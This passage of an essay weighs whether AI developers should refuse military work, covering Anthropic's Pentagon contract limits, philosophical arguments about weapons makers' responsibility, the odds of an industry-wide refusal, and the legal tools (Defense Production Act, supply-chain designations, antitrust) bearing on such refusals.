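Other critics complain that Anthropic's limits allow too much. The surveillance limit protects Americans but not foreigners, and Amodei's statement expressly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. There is a principled reason to consider domestic surveillance worse, since a government can use it to stay in power, and voters then lose the means to remove it. But this doesn't show that mass surveillance of foreigners is acceptable, and Amodei's own essay says that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, wherever the victims live.

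The weapons limit also permits a great deal of killing. Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy", and a model may help find and rank targets as long as a person makes the final decision. Amnesty International says that an unlawful US strike on a school in Minab during the war with Iran killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

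Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the limits concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. This is a fair answer to Luckey, who accuses Anthropic of wanting to choose targets. But it also means that Anthropic does not try to prevent a reckless strike that a person ordered. Neither limit rules out helping to select targets in an unjust war, so someone who thinks such help is wrong has a reason to refuse military work altogether.

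*Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) goes further and calls Amodei's stance "primarily posturing". It argues that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it partnered with Palantir in 2024 and signed its Pentagon contract the next year. Critics cited the same facts against *The Adolescence of Technology* when it came out, and The Decoder added that Palantir helps the US immigration agency ICE track migrants. That makes the partnership awkward for a company whose first limit is about surveillance inside the United States.

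Anthropic's limits were not mere posturing, since it lost its Pentagon business by holding to them. The worry that limits make deeper military involvement look responsible is harder to dismiss. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98 or 99% of the military's uses and that, to its knowledge, nobody on the ground had run into the other 1 or 2%. If so, the limits had not yet hindered the Pentagon or prevented any known misuse. But they helped Anthropic present itself as the careful supplier while it offered to help develop autonomous weapons and, after the break, to keep its models and engineers available at nominal cost during "major combat operations".

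Defenders can answer that the limits were meant for later, when models would be good enough for uses nobody had yet tried, and that keeping a clause in a contract is easier than adding one after the military depends on the use it would restrict. The Pentagon's determination to remove both clauses gives this answer some support, though Michael's wish for identical terms from every supplier would also explain it.

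## The case for refusing altogether

Anthropic's two limits still allow the Pentagon to use Claude to plan a war and find targets. Some people think a developer should not help with such work, and so should sell the military nothing. Much of their case comes from scientists who helped develop weapons in the Second World War and regretted what became of their work.

### Makers lose control of what they make

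Leo Szilard, the physicist who did most to start research on the atomic bomb, wanted the Allies to have one because he feared that Germany would build it first. The Australian philosopher John Forge recounts in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that before the bombs were finished, it became clear that Germany had no bomb program. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues proposed dropping one on an uninhabited island as a demonstration. The government ignored them and used two bombs on Japanese cities. By then Szilard's reason for the work had disappeared, and he had no say over how the bombs were used.

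The mathematician Norbert Wiener's theories of communication and control had helped the Allied effort in the Second World War. When a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for the government during the war, he refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that scientists who worked on the bomb had put unlimited powers in the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust. He would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

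Wiener had worked willingly for the same government during the war, so he was objecting to what it had done since and might do next. But he was wrong about how guided missiles would be used. He could imagine no use for them except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he thought they gave no protection to civilians at home. Armies now use them to shoot down incoming missiles. A developer who refuses because of what the military will do with AI is making the same sort of forecast and could be just as wrong.

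Forge argues that makers lose control of their weapons because weapons research first produces designs, which anyone with the materials and skill can use long after the original weapons have worn out. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 to protect the Soviet Union, and sixty years later al-Qaeda was using it in Iraq. Forge doesn't think designers can avoid this problem by working only on defensive or precise weapons. Defensive weapons can protect an aggressor from retaliation, and a bomb precise enough to avoid a hospital can also be used to hit one.

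Forge gets from loss of control to blame through what he calls the means principle, which says that nobody should knowingly supply others with a way to do harm unless the harm would be justified. A designer cannot know that every later use will be justified. In 2007 Forge still allowed an exception for scientists whose country faced an immediate threat of aggression. They would keep the patent, license the design to the state until the threat had passed, and then have the remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might be utopian.

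### The debate between Galliott and Forge

By 2021 Forge had dropped the exception. *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021) contains four short essays from his debate with Jai Galliott, who studies military ethics at the University of New South Wales and has worked for armed forces. Galliott agrees with Forge that designers bear some responsibility when their weapon kills the wrong people, even if a machine chose the target. They disagree about what a designer should do as a result.

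Galliott argued that because states settle their hardest disputes by force, the companies best able to foresee how a learning weapon might go wrong have an obligation to design it. If they withdraw, "a less reputable manufacturer" may take up the task, and it would be hard to put things right afterwards. He added that a ban on AI in weapons would rule out useful systems, such as a missile that recognizes a red cross and aborts its strike, or a defense against an enemy's autonomous weapons. He compared such a ban to the chemical weapons treaty, which forbids armies to use tear gas in war and so may leave soldiers shooting people they could have driven off with gas.

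Forge replied that providing the means to harm is justified only if there is good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm. By this test, Soviet factories were justified in building T-34 tanks to fight Germany, but designing the tank was not justified, because the Soviet Union later used tanks of the same type to put down uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. He said of the harm that a refusal might allow that "failure to prevent harm is not, according to my system, morally blameworthy." On the unintended effects of a ban, he said that if everyone agreed to it, there would be no such weapons.

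Galliott found Forge's view too demanding. He thought responsibility should come in degrees, because many people design a modern weapon together. He also argued that, by Forge's reasoning, it would be wrong to design cars, since they kill people too. He wrote that states need people to carry out what the public has decided, so it might even be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has approved.

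Forge answered that designers are responsible for an artifact's primary purpose, meaning what they intend it to do. If a terrorist kills people with a truck, the truck's designer is not to blame, because it was designed to haul goods. Only weapons have killing as their primary purpose. He accepted that blame comes in degrees, but not that responsibility does.

Forge has the better argument in the exchange about cars, but his claim that nobody is to blame for failing to prevent harm is hard to accept in every case. If a refusal let an invader win, most people would think the refuser was partly to blame. Galliott assumes that responsible manufacturers will get to build in their restraints. Anthropic's restraints were contractual, not technical, but its experience suggests that a buyer who dislikes them will buy from another developer. And the ban Forge imagines, which everyone agrees to, would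 be something like a treaty among all states. A refusal by every leading US developer would be much less than that, since Chinese developers would continue.

### How well the argument fits AI

The worry about control fully applies to frontier AI, since Anthropic can neither monitor nor shut off the copies of Claude on classified networks. Google may be in a similar position. Under its contract, its models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its models and little knowledge of them.

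AI may not outlast its purpose the way a rifle does. The AK-47 still works after eighty years, while a model that is never updated or replaced quickly falls behind its competitors. The software around the model, the trained staff and the habit of letting a model draw up target lists are likely to last longer, and a new president inherits them all. A developer who works with the military because it trusts the present administration is therefore also helping future administrations.

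Forge's argument is weakest when applied to general-purpose models, because they are not weapons. By his test of primary purpose, a chatbot that people use to write emails seems more like the truck than the rifle. The means principle clearly applies, however, to a company that adapts the model to help select targets. Taken alone, then, Forge's argument supports refusing to work on weapons and targeting. It doesn't show that a developer should refuse all military work, which would include helping soldiers fill out travel forms.

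### Complicity

One argument for refusing altogether is that anyone who helps an organization shares responsibility for what it does. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said on a Carnegie Council podcast that people troubled by their company's conduct cannot excuse themselves by saying it also does good things. She said they have to ask whether their job is consistent with the values they hold in private life.

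Schwarz drew on Günther Anders, a philosopher of technology who wrote an open letter in 1964 to the son of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Anders asked how so many people could have taken part in industrial murder. Part of his answer was that people in a technological society learn to perform a function within a larger process and stop feeling responsible for what the process does. Military AI divides the work in a similar way. One company trains the model, another builds the platform, a third runs the servers, and an officer approves the target.

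It is hard to say where complicity ends, since the firm that sells the army its boots also keeps it running, as does everyone who pays taxes. Someone who wants AI developers in particular to refuse has to say what makes them different. The best answer is probably that one model can do both the paperwork and the targeting, and that its developer can't tell which it is doing once it is on the military's networks. This is a fair reason to distrust a promise that the work will stay clerical, but a weaker reason to refuse an unclassified chatbot that has no connection to any weapon.

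Schwarz also considers the talk of "defending democracy" a marketing device, and argues that the new military technology companies need live wars to test and improve their products. That charge fits venture-backed weapons startups better than it fits Google or OpenAI, which sell mostly to civilians. Schwarz does not conclude that developers should supply nothing. In *When AI meets the military*, Schwarz and Renic (2026) criticize Anthropic's limits for ignoring the many ways AI can speed up violence and leave less room for moral restraint, but they credit the company for resisting the Pentagon.

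### What Google's staff want

The staff who signed the February letter wanted limits in the contracts. In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers went further and signed a letter urging its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their request would still have left Google free to sell unclassified tools, but the company signed a classified agreement anyway.

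The demand closest to complete refusal comes from a union drive at Google DeepMind's London office. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that the organizers want to end all use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. They also want Google to restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and let individual employees refuse projects on moral grounds. In a vote limited to the union's members at DeepMind, 98% backed the drive.

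*Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two unions asked a British government body on November 12 to order a ballot of about 1,000 people. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the vote was coming soon and put the number at 1,200. According to Steinhorn, management argues that a union may bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company takes.

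Others have left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electrical grids. Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract, using sick leave and holiday time, and resigned in October, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). René Mayrhofer, an Android security engineer and self-described pacifist, told colleagues in a farewell note that Google had lost its moral compass, according to TechSpot.

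These people are in a weaker position than the staff who forced Google out of Project Maven in 2018. Layoffs across the industry have reduced their bargaining power, and one person told Fortune (2026) that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which makes organizing harder. They are also pressuring only one supplier. Liguori has imagined a joint strike by the people behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, but told Steinhorn that nobody was close to one.

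### "Someone else will do it"

Even if Google's staff succeed, the Pentagon can buy from another company. Wiener faced the same objection and conceded that he could "only protest *pro forma*" because the missile engineer could get the paper elsewhere. Fenwick's *Pure Science* (1947), published in a socialist newspaper, called Wiener's refusal honorable but "of limited utility".

Tony Blair applied the objection to a whole country in 2002, when he said that if Britain closed its defense industry, someone else would supply the arms. If acts are judged only by their consequences, we compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't, and acting isn't wrong if the results are the same. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* is therefore mistaken when it argues that even a theory of this kind cannot excuse the arms trade, because an act with bad consequences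 is wrong whoever else would have done it. The article's example is more convincing. If a group of young men are set on robbing an old person, the one who does it is still to blame even if a friend would have done it instead. But explaining why requires a theory in which more than consequences matters.

Bernard Williams made the best-known attempt to defend refusal in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. He imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job is putting a strain on the couple and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man says the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if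 he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research along faster.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objected that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to stop others from doing. George has also built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. Williams thought that demanding he drop this commitment whenever a utilitarian calculation favors it treats him as a channel for other people's projects, and he called this an attack on George's integrity.

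The case applies better to an engineer than to a company. Liguori has commitments in the sense Williams meant, but it is less clear that Google does, because its shareholders, managers and staff want different things.

MacIntosh's *The Sniper and the Psychopath* retells the story with George as a chemist so bad that he would set the project back by years, so even a pacifist could accept the job in good conscience. Few AI researchers would justify staying on those grounds, but some say they stay to steer their company. Turner, who quit DeepMind over the Pentagon deal and wrote about it in Transformer, answered "What steering?" and argued that if employees with ethical concerns could not get one binding provision into that contract, they were unlikely to get one into any other. This is good evidence about Google in 2026, but weaker evidence about a firm whose founders share the staff's concerns.

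### Small contributions and shared ones

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He distinguished the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter from the claim that someone else would make it anyway. Against the first claim, he imagined a hundred bandits who descend on a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. If each bandit steals one bowl of beans, each plainly harms somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that a share in a large harm counts even when nobody could detect it by itself. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who writes a small part of a targeting system.

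Glover thought people are too quick to excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, because they forget side effects such as the example they set to others. But if the outcome truly would be the same, he was less impressed by refusals and suspected refusers of caring too much about their own virtue.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave refusers a better argument. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought that both act wrongly, because together they kill him. He identified the people who together do a harm as the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

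Suppose the Pentagon used frontier AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and could not have done so if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused to supply it. By Parfit's test, the three companies would together have made the surveillance possible, and none could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But if the government could have done the same with an open-weight model, their refusal would not have prevented the surveillance, and they would not meet the test. Parfit applied the same reasoning to benefits. If the three companies together prevent a war, each shares the credit, and an industry-wide refusal would lose that benefit.

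### From one firm to the whole industry

When a single firm refuses, a domestic competitor takes its place, as happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude. A lone refusal may change how careful the supplier is, but it takes little away from the military. The objection that someone else will do the work therefore seriously weakens a firm's case for refusing in order to prevent harm, though it doesn't apply to a firm that refuses simply to avoid taking part.

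If all the leading US developers refused, a weaker supplier might replace them, with models that make more mistakes. The government might build the models itself, which would leave no company in a position to object to anything. Or the developers might not be replaced at all, which would benefit a foreign rival. China's army, for example, might then have the better AI in the next war. We would need evidence to tell which of these would happen, and the answer could differ from one military use to another.

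If the entire industry refused, it would probably make a difference, which both strengthens and weakens the case for refusing. Misuse would be harder, but so would defense, so the industry could not say, as a lone refuser can, that the country loses nothing by the refusal. The replacement might also do a different kind of harm. George's rival would have done the same research faster, whereas a weaker model might do the same targeting but kill more civilians.

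Williams did not think integrity settles every case. In a companion story, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a traveler called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. If saving nineteen lives can outweigh a person's deepest objection to killing, a serious risk of losing a war could outweigh a developer's objection to military work.

### MacIntosh's defense of the arms industry

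MacIntosh draws the opposite lesson from the fact that somebody else will do the work. In his parable, a sniper has wounded one soldier and shoots each comrade who runs out to help. The platoon could retreat, but nobody will abandon the wounded man. Then one member, a psychopath who wants only to get home, kills the wounded man, and the others can leave. MacIntosh thinks arms makers play a similar part in a "division of moral labor". Societies sometimes need weapons, and people who make them for profit spare everyone else the moral stain of doing it.

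He also argues that arms makers should often sell to whoever can pay, because rich societies tend to be better ones. This is the weakest part of his case. Even if that were true, selling to whoever can pay would not stop a rich democracy from turning its weapons on its own citizens.

Division of labor among developers gives a lone refuser some reassurance. If less scrupulous firms will always supply the army, a scrupulous one can stay out without doing much harm to national defense. By the same reasoning, an industry-wide refusal would be disastrous, because no firm would be left to do the job. But the argument is weaker for AI than for rifles. A cynical manufacturer can still make an accurate rifle, while a careless developer's model may mislead its users in ways they don't notice.

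Applied to AI, the different moral views have these implications:

| View | One developer refuses | All leading US developers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Forge: never knowingly provide the means to unjustified harm | Right for weapons work, whoever takes over | Right for weapons work, even if rivals gain |
| Williams: people answer specially for their own acts | Defensible if the work violates a deep commitment | Defensible, unless too much is at stake |
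| Glover: consequences decide, including small ones | Hard to justify unless it influences others | Depends on what replaces the models |
| Parfit: people answer for what they do together | Avoids a share in any joint harm | Right only if it prevents more harm than it causes |
| Galliott: ability to prevent harm creates a duty | Wrong if the replacement is less careful | Wrong if the public has endorsed the work |
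| MacIntosh: somebody has to make the weapons | Acceptable, since others will supply | Wrong, since nobody suitable is left |

Almost all of these views are compatible with the DeepMind staff's most modest demand, a right for individual employees to refuse a project on moral grounds. Even Galliott wants manufacturers to let their engineers turn down certain projects without fear of reprimand. Such a right would barely affect what the Pentagon receives, unless so many employees used it that Google could no longer do the work.

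## Could a refusal by the whole industry hold?

An industry-wide refusal ends as soon as one leading developer breaks it, because the Pentagon then has a good model again. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, imagines how the government might make such companies do what it wants. The scenario assumes that no frontier developer is willing to cooperate, because "the game collapses" if one is.

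### The arithmetic

Suppose that seven firms could supply the military, the number that signed with the Pentagon on May 1, and that each refuses with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.9^7, or about 0.48, so an industry-wide refusal would be slightly more likely to fail than to hold. For it to hold with probability 0.9, each firm would have to refuse with probability 0.985.

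The result depends heavily on how many firms matter and on what pushes them:

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Seven firms decide independently | 0.9^7 | 0.48 |
| Only four firms matter | 0.9^4 | 0.66 |
| Those four must decide again each year for three years | 0.9^12 | 0.28 |
| Staff pressure affects all seven | 0.8 × 0.99^7 + 0.2 × 0.54^7 | 0.75 |
| Government pressure affects all seven | 0.6^7 | 0.03 |
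| Government pressure affects one of the seven | 0.9^6 × 0.3 | 0.16 |

More realistically, four companies would have to refuse: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Their refusal would also have to last, and any of them could give in whenever there is a new contract, a new chief executive or a new war.

Real firms don't decide independently, because their staff know one another, change employers and sign the same letters. In the table's example, there is an 80% chance that a strong protest movement spreads across the whole industry. If it does, each firm refuses with probability 0.99, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.54. Each firm's overall chance of refusing is still 0.9, but the chance that all of them refuse rises to 0.75 because the refusals tend to occur together. If the firms always acted alike, the chance that all of them refuse would be 0.9.

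The government can also press every firm at once. If this lowers each firm's chance of refusing from 0.9 to 0.6, as assumed in the table, a joint refusal becomes almost impossible. It would be easier to threaten or reward only the firm most likely to give in, and lowering that firm's chance of refusing to 0.3 would cause most of the same drop in the chance of a joint refusal.

All these probabilities are invented, and 0.9 is surely too high for at least one firm, since xAI had reportedly accepted unrestricted classified use before Anthropic's deadline. If one firm is almost certain to sell, an industry-wide refusal will almost certainly fail, however committed the other firms are.

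### The most optimistic firm decides

A firm might also break a refusal in good faith. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people share a goal and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each honestly estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The step happens whenever the most optimistic person favors it, and that person's estimate is usually too high.

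Suppose supplying the military would do harm, scored as −1, and each firm's estimate of that score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single firm then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that supplying does good. If seven firms judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 70%.

The industry is far less likely to make the opposite mistake of refusing when supplying would do good. If supplying has a value of +1, a refusal would hold only if all seven firms misjudged it, and the chance of that is about three in a million. This offers some reassurance to people who think an industry-wide refusal would be a disaster, since any one firm could end it.

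Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to pool their evidence, take a vote, or ask themselves why nobody else has acted. An executive who followed this advice after every rival had refused would treat their refusals as evidence against selling. The advice is good if the rivals reached their views separately, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence if one protest movement had pushed them all. The staff pressure that helps a refusal hold therefore also makes it weaker evidence against selling.

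The curse also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. A firm that sells for the revenue isn't selling because it misjudged the public good, so more evidence about the public good may not change its mind.

### Two refusals by physicists

Scientists have tried joint refusals before. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, described one in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Early in 1939 Szilard saw that if a uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons when it splits, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. He asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their measurements of these neutrons, because Germans would read them. Enrico Fermi, his colleague at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed.

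Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not hold back its results. It had published a first paper in March. When Szilard's circle cabled asking it to withhold further results, the group answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press already had news of related work. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The Columbia physicists gave up withholding their results and published as well. That same month, German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility of uranium explosives.

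Physicists began withholding results again in 1940, after the war had begun and the Paris group had stopped publishing. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. Fermi held back his finding that very pure graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

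The effort succeeded in 1940 because the physicists now had a common enemy and their papers had to pass through a few editors. Their governments also wanted secrecy. AI developers who refused to work with the Pentagon would face opposition from their government, and no one like a journal editor could stop one of them from selling to the military.

The other attempt was a refusal to work for the US military itself. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to build a shield against nuclear missiles. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's leading physics departments. The program went on without them. Weapons laboratories and defense contractors did most of the work, and plenty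 of other academics applied for the money.

The pledge did show Congress that many experts thought the shield would not work, and Congress gave Reagan less money for it than he requested. But Congress had other reasons to save money, so it is hard to say how much the physicists influenced the decision.

A pledge by AI researchers might do more to slow the work, because fewer people can replace them. According to jhallard, the knowledge of a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading developer and a middling one. But enough researchers at every leading company would have to refuse at the same time.

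### Compelling a developer to sell

Even if every firm wanted to refuse, the government might not let them. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the two main powers the act gives the president over suppliers. The government regularly uses the act to put its orders ahead of other customers' for products a company already sells. It can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

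Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to AI models. If the government demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, its lawyers could argue that it was the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone, so the government would be demanding a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language on allocation favors the government, though neither side is certain to win.

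If the government instead ordered Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests, the company would have a better case. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, finds that the Act does not clearly require companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge rejected this, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant such a power, but the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts came to regard training a model as expression.

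A complete refusal could be easier to overcome than Anthropic's limits were, because a developer that sells a chatbot to millions of civilians cannot easily claim it does not supply the product. It could insist on its usual terms of sale, including any bans on harmful uses, but it would then be supplying the military under limits instead of refusing completely.

A refusal by all the developers would also give the president a better argument for using the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This is difficult to show while three competitors are eager to sell, but it would be much easier if every developer refused.

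Disobeying an order risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a court for quick relief. He writes that Hegseth "doesn't need to win in court", since a credible threat may be enough to change a company's behavior without an order. The threat did not change Anthropic's behavior, and by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation and a government-wide ban, according to Lawfare.

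Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate's draft stopgap bill, in *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), extended those provisions and a law on sharing cyber threats to December 11. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that a stopgap was keeping the cyber law's protections in place. The Defense Production Act is therefore probably in force too, but only for another week unless Congress acts.

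A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a longer extension that would confine these powers to declared emergencies. That might not protect the developers much, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

The developers also could not decide alone to switch off models they had already delivered. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memorandum in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approved.

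### Punishing a developer that refuses

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code concerns sabotage and similar acts by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

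Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Anthropic's designation under section 3252 on August 27. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum, most of which depended on the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing that the Fifth Amendment required. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and not authorized by the statute.

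Lin pointed out that days earlier Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She also set aside his order that military contractors stop all business with the company, calling it a "secondary boycott" that no statute authorized. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that an appeal was likely.

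On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk under this law even if it has no bad motive. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off a deployed model. Katsas replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

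The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because it was applying a broader law. But the two courts disagreed about the facts, since Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which the law lists with words such as "sabotage", covers only deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress never meant the law to reach a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling lets the Pentagon threaten each developer in turn, and a joint refusal is least likely to hold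 when every developer faces the same pressure.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility, and had excused him from giving the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision has been publicly reported since.

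The ruling is less certain to apply to a developer that refused all military work. The majority was concerned with Claude's continued presence in the Pentagon's systems, and a company with nothing there gives the Pentagon less to exclude. Even Thayer (2026), who criticizes Lin's decision, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may "decline" the government's business. But defense contractors use commercial models in their Pentagon work, so a developer could still lose those customers if it were designated. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its own losses in the billions. If the courts restored Hegseth's wider order to contractors, a refusal could become very expensive for a company that also needs Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run its models.

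If all the leading developers refused, designating them would make little sense. The Pentagon would be banning products that nobody would sell it, and its contractors would lose the best civilian tools. Designation works well for isolating one company, and probably for frightening the others, but compulsion would be more useful against a united industry.

### Taking a developer over

The government might also take control of a developer, though it could not easily do so under present law. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let this power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. A president would therefore probably need a new statute to nationalize an AI company.

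jhallard assumes that a determined government would get one, and asks whether it would be worth having. In the scenario, the government first obtains a copy of the existing model, which soon falls behind. It then demands a newer one, finds that the model refuses some military tasks, and forces the company to retrain it. Several senior researchers resign. The others work more slowly, investors worry about further interference, and the company can no longer raise the money it has promised to spend on computing. The government bails it out in return for seats on the board, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

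The scenario's account of researchers leaving is plausible, because leading researchers are often already rich and can easily move. But in this thought experiment, everything goes wrong for the government. Some researchers would stay because they were patriotic or wanted the pay, and jhallard concedes that many military uses do not need the best model. The government could also direct chips and electricity to a weaker but willing company. The government would be most tempted to nationalize AI companies during a war, when the public would have little sympathy for those who refused.

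### Would antitrust law let the firms agree?

The developers could make a joint refusal more likely to last by promising one another to keep it, but the promise might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have treated some joint refusals to deal, known as group boycotts, as illegal without asking whether they did any harm. Each company can still legally decide for itself whom to sell to, even if several separately reach the same decision.

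One precedent suggests that a joint refusal by developers could be illegal. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was an illegal boycott, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers argued that higher fees would give their clients a better defense.

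AI developers who sought no financial gain would have a better case than the lawyers did. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. When it ruled against the lawyers in 1990, it distinguished the two cases because the lawyers stood to gain financially. But the Mississippi boycotters were customers, not competing sellers, and the Court has not decided whether competing suppliers may jointly refuse a government on moral grounds. The developers would risk becoming the test case, and a Justice Department under the president would decide whether to sue. An agreement to impose common limits carries a similar risk, because competitors generally may not set their terms of sale together.

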